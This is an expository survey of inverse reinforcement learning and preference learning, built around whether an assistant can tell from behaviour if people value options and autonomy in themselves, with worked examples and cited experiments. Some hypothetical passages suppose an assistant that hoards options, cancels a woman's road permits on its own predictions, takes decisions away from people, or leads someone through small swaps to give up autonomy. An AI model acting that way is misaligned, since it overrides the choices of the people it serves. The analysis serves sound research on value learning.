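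In a test of the method, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, which made every corner seem close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from each, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was slower when the value function had more weight, and faster when the stretches being compared had the same ending. The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, which real people may not do.

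A designer could test whether people value options in themselves by having them compare experiences that end the same way but differ in which options were open earlier. For example, a person could compare two completed holidays with the same events, where the roads were open throughout one and closed until the last day of the other. If she used no roads in either but consistently preferred the first, that would be evidence that she values open roads in themselves. It would not be proof, because people sometimes judge a decision by whether it was wise at the time, such as wearing a seat belt on a journey without a crash. The learner's description of a state would also have to include which roads were open. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, notes that people may attach rewards to states as they picture them, and that a learner then has to find out what those states are.

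### What demonstrations can settle

The theorems about conflation concern comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Classical IRL instead learns from demonstrations. It uses the transition function to predict behaviour, so it can explain an unpleasant action by what the action leads to.

Suppose such a learner observes the woman asking for leave and then travelling as soon as she gets a free week. It is given the odds of getting leave and, for simplicity, the values of work (0) and a trip (20). It would never assign a free week 16.8, because someone with that reward would not go on the trip. If she acts optimally, a free week must be worth less than 1.25 points to her, or she would keep every week free, and more than −20, or she would not ask for leave. That range includes −1, which would mean she puts up with the free week to get the trip, and 1, which would mean she also likes having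 the week open. Her choices therefore rule out the disastrous value of 16.8 but don't show whether she values free weeks for their own sake.

Even this much depends on the learner having the right transition function and on the person believing it too. The driver with nine side streets might value them only because a friend sometimes calls and invites her over. If the learner's model includes those calls and their frequency, it can treat the side streets as a means. If the model omits them, the side streets have no use in it, and any value they have for her will look intrinsic. The model must also include changes in her own tastes as part of the state. False beliefs can also make a means look like an end. A woman may keep renewing her permit for the quarry road because she wrongly thinks it is the only way out in a flood. A learner that has a correct map and assumes she does too will infer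 that she likes the road itself.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations. A person comparing two stretches of behavior sees how each turned out and can judge whether it gave her what she wanted, while a person taking an action reveals only what she expected from it.

### Hoarding options and removing them

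An assistant that treats options as an end when the person wants them as a means will hoard them. It might renew every permit, hold refundable tickets until they expire, and keep weeks free for trips that it never books. This error seems especially likely with options. A person can usually hold an option for a long time with little loss, its value comes mostly from what it leads to, and it often can't be used again. These are close to the conditions under which Marklund and colleagues expect even slight conflation of means and ends to do serious harm.

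The opposite error is to mistake an end for a means. Suppose an assistant uses Kreps's model to explain why the first woman likes open roads, and so expects her to want an outing in 30% of years. It has its own pass and can take her wherever it predicts she will want to go. Cancelling her three permits would save a fee worth 0.1 points. If it can foresee 90% of her outings, it keeps the permits, because it expects her to lose 0.3 points from missed outings without them. If it can foresee 98%, the expected loss is only 0.06 points, so it cancels them. The town is now worth 5.1 points to her instead of 8, because she wanted the roads open and never wanted the outings. Under this model, an assistant has less reason to leave people options as it gets better at predicting what they will want.

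A longer record of choices would not protect the woman with the permits. If she used none of the roads for ten years, an assistant that can treat options only as means would conclude that she overestimates her need for them, and would cancel the permits more readily. She may not notice for years, since her holidays in the town would go on as before, whereas the woman whose assistant keeps her diary empty will eventually ask why she never travels.

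## Does more behavioural data fix the problem?

In the permit case, ten more years of data made the assistant more confident in a mistake. A different kind of data might have corrected it. An observer can watch someone make the same choices for longer, watch her in different surroundings, or watch other people as well. Each removes some errors, but a few remain even with all three.

### More evenings at the same roundabout

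The driver in the first example takes the river road on seven evenings in ten. With only ten evenings of data, the standard error on that 70% is about 14 percentage points. After 10,000 evenings it is less than half a point, so the observer knows her policy almost exactly.

Her policy still fixes only one fact about her reward. With β at 1, a 70% share means that the river road is worth 0.85 points more to her than the ring road. It has 4 more kilometres of river and takes 6 more minutes on average. If she values each kilometre at w points and each minute costs her c points, then

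4w − 6c = 0.85

The designer fixed c at 0.2 and found a w of 0.51, but c = 0.5 with w = 0.96 and c = 0 with w = 0.21 fit equally well. Data from more evenings would make the 0.85 more precise but wouldn't favour any of these pairs.

A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a group of reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what these groups contain under the usual behavioural models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest case is scaling. If the driver always chose the best option, doubling all her rewards would not change her choices. Under the Boltzmann rule with β fixed, doubling them would raise the river road's share from 70% to 84%, so her choices do depend on the scale. But a learner that doesn't know β can't infer the scale from her choices, because halving β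 cancels the doubling. This ambiguity matters little, since doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one can pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this,

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are best. Take the woman with the free weeks, and suppose that γ is 0.9 and that Φ is 10 for a free week and 0 for everything else. Entering a free week now earns her an extra 9 points, each further free week costs her 1, and leaving costs her 10. If she enters and leaves a week later, she gains 9 and then loses 10, which counts as 9 from where she started. If she stays one more week, she loses 0.9 for staying and 8.1 for leaving, which is again 9. Every plan nets out at zero, so she has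 no reason to behave differently. A designer who noticed only the 9 points for entering a free week might conclude that she loved being free, although the same behaviour fits a reward with no such bonus.

In an extreme case given by Rawat and Rust, a learner can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, which is −0.36 for the river road and −1.20 for the ring road. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but it is only her policy in another form.

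None of this matters much if the machine will act in the same environment where the learner watched the person. Skalse and Abate prove that if she follows the Boltzmann rule and the learner knows β, unlimited data determines her reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Neither affects how the reward ranks policies in that environment. Perfectly optimal behaviour would be less informative, because it identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest. Under the Boltzmann rule, how often she makes a mistake shows how much she minds it.

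Different scores can fit the same choices but predict different ones when conditions change. So far a clear run on the ring road has scored −3.6 and a jam −5.6, which averages −4 when one evening in five is jammed. Scores of 0 and −20 also average −4, so a driver who dreads jams but doesn't otherwise mind the ring road would make the same choices. If roadworks then cause a jam every other evening, the first pair of scores predicts that she will take the river road 81% of the time, while the second predicts 99.9%.

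Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transition function, however small, allows this kind of disagreement. In the worst case, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure permits. A designer can exclude the driver who dreads jams by assuming that the reward depends only on minutes and kilometres, but data from 10,000 evenings of driving would not exclude her without that assumption.

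### Five evenings on changed roads

The observer might have two explanations for the driver's behaviour, that she likes the river or that she likes having side streets. Under either one, she takes the river road with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between the explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Here that ratio is 1 every evening, whichever road she takes, so if the odds start even, they are still even after 10,000 evenings.

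Now the city closes the side streets along the river and opens several along the ring road. If she likes the river, she should still take the ring road with probability 0.3. If she likes side streets, the probability is, say, 0.8. Each evening that she takes the ring road multiplies the odds in favour of side streets by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Five such evenings in a row would bring the odds to about 135 to 1, and four out of five would bring them to about 14 to 1.

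But she might also be acting from habit. When her children were small, she took roads with turnings so that she could drop them at their friends' houses, and she still takes such roads without caring whether she can turn off. If she is acting from habit, the probability that she takes the ring road is also 0.8. If all three explanations start out equally likely, then after five evenings on the ring road the river explanation has a probability of 0.4% and the other two have 49.8% each. Another thousand such evenings would all but eliminate the river explanation, but habit and a liking for side streets would still be equally likely.

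To break the tie, the observer needs a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour. The city could ask her to pay a small toll to keep the side streets open, which someone acting from habit would have no reason to pay. The observer would run that test only if its hypotheses already included habit.

### What varied environments can identify

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) distinguished two sources of ambiguity in inferring a reward function from behaviour, which Mindermann and Armstrong summarise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Representational ambiguity covers scaling the reward function and adding a constant to it. No data can rule this out, but it is harmless. Experimental ambiguity comes from watching the person in too few environments. An observer can remove it by watching her in a class of environments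 that includes every possible transition function, provided that she acts optimally in all of them.

Far fewer environments can be enough. Rawat and Rust report that Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) prove that two environments identify a reward up to a constant if their transition functions differ sufficiently. This works because potential shaping has to fit the environment. A shaped reward can't be detected in one environment because its bonuses and penalties cancel out there. In another environment the same actions lead to different states, so the bonuses and penalties usually stop cancelling and her behaviour no longer fits the false reward. For example, the two sets of scores for the ring road agreed while one evening in five was jammed, but observing her during a few weeks of heavier traffic would distinguish them.

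Cao and colleagues assume that the person's choices follow the maximum entropy model and that her reward depends only on the state and the action. The second assumption fails for the woman who values open roads for themselves. She goes to the town in 73% of years when three roads are open and in 27% when only one is. If the two situations are equally common, a learner that gives the town and the resort one score each will fit her choices best by scoring them equally, which implies that she doesn't care where she goes and that her choices are noisy. A learner with the number of open roads among its features would fit much better. It would model her preference for the town as falling from +1 to −1 when two roads close, so each road is worth 1 point to her. A learner can therefore recover the value of having options from varied environments, but only if it can represent that value, and even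 then her choices don't distinguish her from the woman who expects to use the roads.

The data is also hard to get. Rawat and Rust call experiments of this kind a luxury, and economists usually replace the second environment with an assumption that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that readers who stop reading get zero reward from then on. This determines the value of every other choice. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly while its other rewards and its forecasts are inaccurate. The assumption seems risky for someone who values deciding for herself, because walking away is the natural action to assign zero reward, and she may care a good deal about being the one who decides to leave.

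### The planner and the reward

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the driver turns her wants into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption, and their argument has six steps.

1. Treat the person as a pair. She has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. Her policy is p(R).
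2. Give the observer perfect data. It knows what she would do in every state, so watching her any longer would teach it nothing.
3. Find the pairs that fit. Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner could produce her actual policy whatever reward it was given.
4. Prefer simple pairs. This is Occam's razor, which usually rescues a learner from having too many explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
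5. Notice that some absurd pairs are very simple. In one, the driver wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, she gets a point for whatever she in fact does and always takes the point on offer. To write either program, one needs a description of her policy and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter than that, because running its planner on its reward produces her policy.
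6. Reverse a sensible pair. Replace R with −R, and replace p with a planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

We therefore can't use behaviour and simplicity alone to distinguish a person who pursues what she wants from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. An assistant that guessed wrong could do great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an earlier proof that, if any reward function might be the true one, every policy a machine could follow risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

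More environments don't help, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions as the sensible one in every environment. When the side streets move to the ring road, a driver who likes them and chooses well follows them there, and so does a driver who dislikes them and always picks the road she likes least. Amin and Singh's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the person acts optimally.

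One weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that reversing a reward or a planner takes little code in any reasonable language. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of every human bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture.

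It is implausible that the driver hates everything she chooses, and a designer can rule it out with one mild assumption. The argument matters more when two planners are both believable. In the experiment by Owens and colleagues, people gave up some of their expected earnings to bet on their own answers. Perhaps they wanted control and chose well. Or perhaps they wanted only money but were biased towards their own answers, even after estimating the odds. Both explanations predict the same bets. An assistant using the first explanation would leave decisions to people, while one using the second would take decisions away from them to correct the mistake.

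### When the behavioural model is wrong

A learner has to assume some planner in order to get started, and whatever it assumes will be at least slightly wrong. This is misspecification. Skalse and Abate describe it with two functions. Let g be the way people's rewards in fact lead to their behaviour, and let f be the way the learner thinks they do. A person with reward R behaves according to g(R), and with enough data the learner settles on a reward R̂ that explains this behaviour by its own lights:

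f(R̂) = g(R)

More data brings the learner closer to R̂, but it doesn't change the distance between R̂ and R, which depends on how f differs from g.

For example, a learner can be wrong about which options were available. Suppose that roadworks close the ring road on half of all evenings and the driver's log doesn't record this. When both roads are open, she takes the ring road 60% of the time, so she takes the river road on 70% of all evenings. A learner that assumes both roads are always open infers that she values the river road 0.85 points more than the ring road, but she actually values it 0.41 points less. The learner should still be unsure after only ten evenings, but after 10,000 it is almost certain of a preference she doesn't have.

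If the ring road never opened, she would take the river road every evening, and with each trip the learner would raise its estimate of how much she likes the river. This error is especially dangerous for autonomy because the fewer alternatives someone has, the more strongly she seems to prefer what she does, so a lack of options looks like contentment. In 2020, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied errors about which options a person has and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that these errors are sometimes catastrophic.

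Some misspecification is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. If it only has to find the best policy, it still succeeds with anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the exact probabilities. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification.

Errors about the discount factor γ or the transition function are worse. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error in either can leave the learner with a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the learner uses a γ of 0.90, and the reward it infers includes a potential of 1,000 for free weeks. Entering a free week then adds 900 points, and leaving it a week later subtracts 1,000. After discounting, these cancel exactly when γ is 0.90. For a woman whose γ is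 really 0.91, the later loss counts as 910, so each free week lowers her total by 10 points, enough to outweigh most of the rewards in her life. With a potential of 10, she would lose only 0.1 points.

A learner that avoided very large rewards might rarely run into this case, and the theorems don't show how often real learners do. The experimental evidence is less discouraging. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021) found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that better models reduce them. The standard models leave plenty of room for improvement. They assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, but psychologists have long found that people give extra weight to the immediate future.

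### More people

Watching other people helps if their mistakes differ. If one driver doesn't know about a shortcut and another does, their records together contain more information than either alone. But if everyone shares a bias, a learner that averages over a million drivers will still treat it as a preference.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine people's records without averaging them. For each person, the designer sets a limit ε on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible total reward. The feasible set contains every reward function under which all of the people stay within their limits. Adding another person's record can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

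She is certain to shrink it if she does enough that is new and her limit, ε, is tight enough. Kim and colleagues prove that an ε below α/n is enough, where n is the number of combinations of state and action that earlier people tried and α is the share of her time that she spends on new combinations. If earlier people tried 20 combinations and she spends 30% of her time on new ones, an ε below 0.015 is enough, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. But a thousand more people who do what everyone else does may add nothing.

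In a simulated test, people had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each person knew how to use only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best route fell short of the maximum under the learned reward. This shortfall fell from 0.389 with data from one person to 0.043 with data from 20. With a maximum entropy learner, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these people went the wrong way most of the time.

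They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned from five demonstrators, each competent with one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned reward scored a perfect answer higher than a nearly perfect one 75% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for the maximum entropy method.

These results show that a learner can find the best behaviour without seeing it. But the method depends on the declared limits, which are assumptions about how rational people are. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits by trial and error when they are unknown. A reward that scores all behaviour equally also passes every test, because nobody can fall short under it. To avoid choosing that reward, the learner looks for the one that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be bad.

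The method also assumes that everyone is pursuing the same reward. If half the drivers want side streets and the other half want speed, no reward may pass every test until the limits are so loose that almost any reward does. One could perhaps apply the method to a single person, treating her on tired and rested evenings as two demonstrators with different limits. This would help with her mistakes, but she would still need to want the same things on both kinds of evening.

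### Adding assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong don't think their theorem is a reason to give up. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope a machine would need only a few.

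People agree less about the hard cases. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. It seems at least as debatable whether paying for roads one never uses is sensible. If a designer assumes that people who pay for unused roads are making a mistake, no amount of behavioural data will lead the learner to infer that they value having options.

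Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the planner, either starting from something close to the Boltzmann rule or using tasks with known rewards. They concluded that the approach faces serious practical difficulties. Autonomy adds another difficulty, because nobody has a set of tasks in which the value people place on deciding for themselves is known in advance. A designer could learn how people err when they play for points and assume they err the same way about their freedom, but that would be another normative assumption.

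Resource-rational models treat many biases as good uses of limited time and attention. The driver may follow roads with turnings because comparing routes every evening isn't worth the effort. If so, she should start comparing them when enough is at stake, so a large enough toll on roads with turnings would help to distinguish habit from a real liking for them. Mindermann and Armstrong think a learner could in theory use these models to work out which planners to expect. But they consider the approach extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

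A more modest response is to keep every reward that fits and look for the predictions they share. Suppose one of two new roads has 2 more kilometres of river than the other and takes 3 minutes longer. Every pair of weights that fits the driver's record gives the slower road an advantage of 0.42 points, and so predicts that she will take it 60% of the time. If that road instead has 4 more kilometres of river and takes no longer, the predictions from the three earlier pairs range from 70% to 98%. Rawat and Rust report that economists have shown that some important forecasts hold for every reward that fits, while others don't. Where a machine needs a single reward, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli (2025) propose taking one from the centre of the feasible set. That is a reasonable compromise, but being in the centre doesn't make a reward more likely to be the true one.

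Inferring beliefs and preferences together is harder still. In a problem with ten states and two actions, a person's policy is ten numbers. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers to infer from those ten, covering her rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about where actions lead. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that her beliefs are correct, which leaves only her preferences to infer. Anderson and colleagues did the reverse in a 2025 study of professional tennis players. They assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and used the direction of each serve to infer the player's beliefs about the chances of winning. That assumption works in tennis because the rules define success.

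No such rule exists for the woman with the quarry permit, and ten renewals are no better than one at showing whether she likes having the road open or has a false belief about floods. It would be more useful to show her another way out in a flood and see whether she renews again. If she stops, she probably wanted the road for use in a flood. If she carries on, she may value having it open, or she may just be renewing out of habit.

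## What have algorithms that learn several values from behaviour achieved?

The woman who keeps renewing her quarry permit may have several reasons for it, but a learner with one reward function has to put them all into one number. Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning gives the learner a separate reward function for each value,

R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a))

and a list of weights w for each person, who then acts to maximise w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ. Two people can share all the reward functions and differ only in their weights. The weighted sum is still an ordinary reward function, so this adds nothing to the trade-offs a learner can represent, but it does show which part of the total comes from which value.

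### What a value means and how much it counts

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a single reward function combines, a value's grounding and a person's value system. The grounding is what the value means in a particular domain, expressed as a score for each action in each state. The value system is the person's overall ranking of the alternatives, which depends on how much each value matters to her.

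In their example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4. She therefore takes the highway, even though it is less efficient and efficiency matters more to her. The weights also depend on the units, since measuring time in minutes instead of hours would shrink its weight by a factor of 60.

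The method learns the groundings first, one value at a time:

1. Collect pairs of trajectories, which are records of what someone did and where it led.
2. Ask experts how much better one trajectory serves the value than the other, as a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie.
3. Have a neural network score every step, add up the scores along each trajectory, and turn the difference into a predicted number with the Boltzmann rule. A difference of 1 gives 0.73.
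4. Adjust the network to bring its predictions closer to the experts' numbers, and repeat.

The experts have to say how much better one trajectory is than another because rankings alone don't define a value precisely enough. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, adapted here to holidays. Holiday A scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for autonomy, B scores 0 and 1, and C comes between them on both. A woman likes A best and C least. If C scores 0.3 on each value, weights of 0.6 for pleasure and 0.4 for autonomy explain her ranking. If C scores 0.3 for pleasure and 0.7 for autonomy, no weights do, because preferring A to B requires more weight on pleasure and preferring B to C requires more weight on autonomy. Rankings on each value can't distinguish these two cases, because C comes between A and B in both.

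Next, the method learns one person's weights from her behaviour. It uses the maximum entropy version of the loop that found the weight for kilometres of river, but replaces the features with the learned groundings. It adjusts the weights until the model takes each action in each state about as often as she does, rather than until the feature totals match.

The method learns only the weights from the person's behaviour. Whoever drew up the list and made the comparisons chose the separate values, so the method cannot discover a value that nobody listed. Rawat and Rust consider such omissions inevitable with real demonstrations.

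The method also requires everyone to share roughly the same groundings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is realistic for some medical values, including autonomy, but not for every multicultural society. It seems optimistic for autonomy in general. Two drivers might give autonomy equal weight, though one takes it to mean having roads to choose from and the other takes it to mean not being told which to take.

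### Firefighters and Shanghai drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people to whom they had assigned values. In one test, a firefighter in a burning high-rise acts on two values, professionalism and "proximity", which here means saving as many lives as possible no matter what. Evacuating people from a fierce fire without knowing the state of the building scores well on proximity and badly on professionalism.

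After receiving 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learner produced groundings that ranked random pairs of trajectories in the same order as the true groundings at least 98.7% of the time. This held for all six sets of weights used to combine the groundings. The learner also recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. The values were sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (slower roads) and efficiency (short travel times). The learner recovered these groundings almost perfectly. Its policy matched the true one for all ten simulated drivers, apart from ties between equally good routes, although the learner got some of the weights wrong.

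| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The errors arise because fast roads tend to save both fuel and time. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight and another weighted all three values equally, yet their average totals on each value differed by no more than 0.002. Their records are so similar that no learner could reliably tell which driver gives weight to saving fuel.

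The learned weights fully succeed at predicting behaviour in the same surroundings, but they would fail if a change broke the correlation between fuel and time. Suppose a new road saves 1 unit of time, uses 4 extra units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The driver in the top row gains 0.67 points by taking it. Under her learned weights she would lose 0.145, so the model wrongly predicts that she will avoid it. Autonomy and pleasure may be correlated in the same way if the roads with the most turnings are also the most pleasant. An algorithm with exact definitions of both values could then still infer from a hedonist's choices that she gives autonomy a large weight.

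These simulations also gave the learner very favourable conditions. It was given each simulated person's exact policy, which is equivalent to unlimited data, and the simulated people considered things outside the list only to break ties. The firefighters varied their choices in the way the learner assumed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would apply to real data.

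### What happened with real travellers

The 2025 study did use human choices, but they came from a survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each chose nine times between two hypothetical train journeys. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They counted a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter gap between trains. If it was better on only one of these, they left the comparison to the model.

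With one set of weights for everybody, the model matched 80.7% of the choices and put nearly all the weight on comfort. The travellers are unlikely to have cared so little about time and money. The researchers suspect that the model exploited the 28% of cases in which they hadn't specified which journey was more comfortable. The network that scored comfort also received each journey's price and duration as inputs, so its scores may have reflected some of both. The scores agreed with every comparison the researchers had labelled, but they probably didn't measure comfort alone.

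Dividing the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised the match to 84.5%. About 262 people fell into a group that mostly valued comfort, 88 into one that mostly valued time and 38 into one that mostly valued money. The algorithm had no information about why anyone was travelling, but 23% of the group that valued time were on business, compared with 9% of the whole sample. This is some evidence that the weights reflect real differences between people.

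A network with no named values matched about 96% of the choices. It had roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers for 3,492 choices, so it may have memorised some of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values. When they fixed the meanings of the values before fitting the weights, the match fell to 75%. On these data at least, the model predicted better when it had more freedom to change what the values meant.

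None of these experiments included autonomy among the values to be learned. The closest case is a healthcare project, cited by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, that used studies with human participants to learn what four principles of medical ethics mean, including autonomy. The project learned this grounding from highly structured answers, and it leaves open how much weight patients' behaviour would show they give to autonomy.

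Grounding autonomy for the drive home would be harder than grounding fuel use. The method scores a trajectory by adding up the scores of its steps, which depend on the features the designer supplies. For autonomy, those features would have to include which side streets were open and who chose the road. Autonomy in the sense of living by values one endorses may not be a sum over steps.

### Good predictions and bad behaviour

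A method can predict preferences well and still learn rewards that lead to poor policies. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a smaller version of the firefighter task, with 15 simulated people. One method learned from a fixed set of comparisons and predicted 91.5% of the preferences in a separate test set. But when an algorithm trained policies on the learned rewards, the worst policy fell 46.7 points short of the best policy for the person's true weights.

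The new method keeps asking for comparisons during training, including some about what the half-trained policies do. It predicted 96.8% of preferences, which is only slightly better, but its worst shortfall was 0.17 points. The likely reason is that training pushes a policy towards whatever the learned reward scores highly, including behaviour unlike anything in the original comparisons. Asking about that behaviour exposes errors in the learned reward. A high score on past preferences is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will act well on someone's behalf.

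In a second task, a simulated car balanced reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The new method predicted 90.8% of the simulated people's overall preferences, but matched their judgement of which of two trips was more comfortable only 74.8% of the time. It predicted their preferences fairly well without having learned what comfort meant to them, so it fell short of the standard of representing why they chose.

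### Priorities and thresholds

All the methods so far use linear weights. Even work designed for noisy answers tends to use them. For example, *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that the comparisons reflect a hidden set of linear weights. None of these methods could represent T, who insists on autonomy of at least 3 before she considers pleasure.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, replace the weighted sum with an order of priority. Their model compares two options on the most important reward first, and moves to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. On reward i, option x is significantly better than option y with probability

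Pᵢ(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ [rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ]))

where εᵢ is the smallest difference that counts and αᵢ sets how consistent the person is. With two rewards, the chance that she prefers x is

P₁(x over y) + P₁(no significant difference) × P₂(x over y)

The learner fits the rewards, their order and the thresholds together. T fits this model if r₁ is her autonomy, capped at 3, and r₂ is her pleasure. Between (4, 5) and (2, 20), r₁ is 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so she takes (4, 5) however much pleasure the other option offers. Between (4, 5) and (3, 8), r₁ is 3 for both, so she takes (3, 8) because it offers more pleasure.

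Hüyük and colleagues applied the model to about 2.5 million comparisons implied by the allocation of donated livers in the United States in 2019. They described each possible match by the patient's need (how soon she would die without a transplant) and benefit (how much longer she would live with one). Under a single reward function, a day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the differences between patients. In the priority model, need came first, with a weight of 0.0139 a day and a threshold of 0.894. Dividing the threshold by the weight gives about 64 days. When the gap in need exceeded roughly that, almost no benefit could outweigh it.

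This is a threshold learned from real decisions, which none of the linear methods could have found, but it may describe a procedure more than anyone's values. The American system offers livers to the sickest patients first, and doctors then accept or refuse them partly on expected benefit. Because of that order, need would come first in the data even if every doctor traded it off smoothly against expected benefit.

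The same researchers also simulated cancer doctors whose first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a minimum and whose second was to shrink the tumour. The priority model predicted 92.4% of an expert's preferences, compared with 89.1% for a single reward function, so a learner can miss a threshold entirely and lose only about three percentage points of accuracy. The difference in treatment was larger, as the expert would have preferred the results of the priority model's policy about 69% of the time, though this figure varied a good deal between runs.

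Hüyük and colleagues point out that preferences can be circular when people ignore small differences. Suppose a woman disregards any difference in autonomy of less than 1. Writing each option as (autonomy, pleasure), she would swap (1.2, 0) for (0.6, 2), and then that for (0, 4), because each swap reduces her autonomy by only 0.6 and brings more pleasure. But she prefers (1.2, 0) to (0, 4), where the loss of autonomy is 1.2. An assistant that offered her one swap at a time could lead her to give up autonomy that she would have refused to give up all at once.

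A person may also be unable to rank two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two options are incomparable, which is a separate answer from equally good. The learner treats this answer as a sign that values conflict. In the model, the answer is more likely when the options differ more unevenly across values, and a parameter γ sets how sensitive the person is to such conflict. With typical settings for the rest of the model, a person choosing between the earlier options (4, 5) and (2, 20) almost always calls them incomparable when γ is 1, but picks (2, 20) about 99% of the time when γ is 0.1. No value of γ makes (4, 5) the likelier choice on these scores, so the model allows for people who hesitate between values but still not for T.

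The extra answer also makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more values, no model that handles the clear cases sensibly can have a convex loss function. Convexity guarantees that step-by-step adjustment ends at the best answer. The designer must also specify the number of values in advance.

### Learning what someone will never do

Another way to go beyond weights is to infer constraints, which are things a person won't or can't do, whatever the reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) learn constraints that everybody shares together with preferences that differ. Their algorithm sorts the recorded trips into types of traveller and fits weights for each type with the maximum entropy loop. Then, from the places nobody visited, it repeatedly forbids the one whose removal makes the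 recorded trips most probable, until the improvement becomes too small.

Ruling out a place makes the recorded trips more probable because the probabilities of all possible trips add up to 1. If three routes are equally attractive and nobody takes the third, each recorded trip has a probability of one third. If the third is forbidden, the probability rises to one half.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two simulated travellers, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. From ten trips by each, the algorithm located the forbidden squares with an error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. In 50 further runs, it found about 95% of the forbidden squares, but about 13% of the squares it marked as forbidden were open. Treating all the trips as coming from one type of traveller gave almost the same error (0.027, compared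 with 0.023 for two types), so telling the travellers apart probably contributed little to the advantage over the earlier methods.

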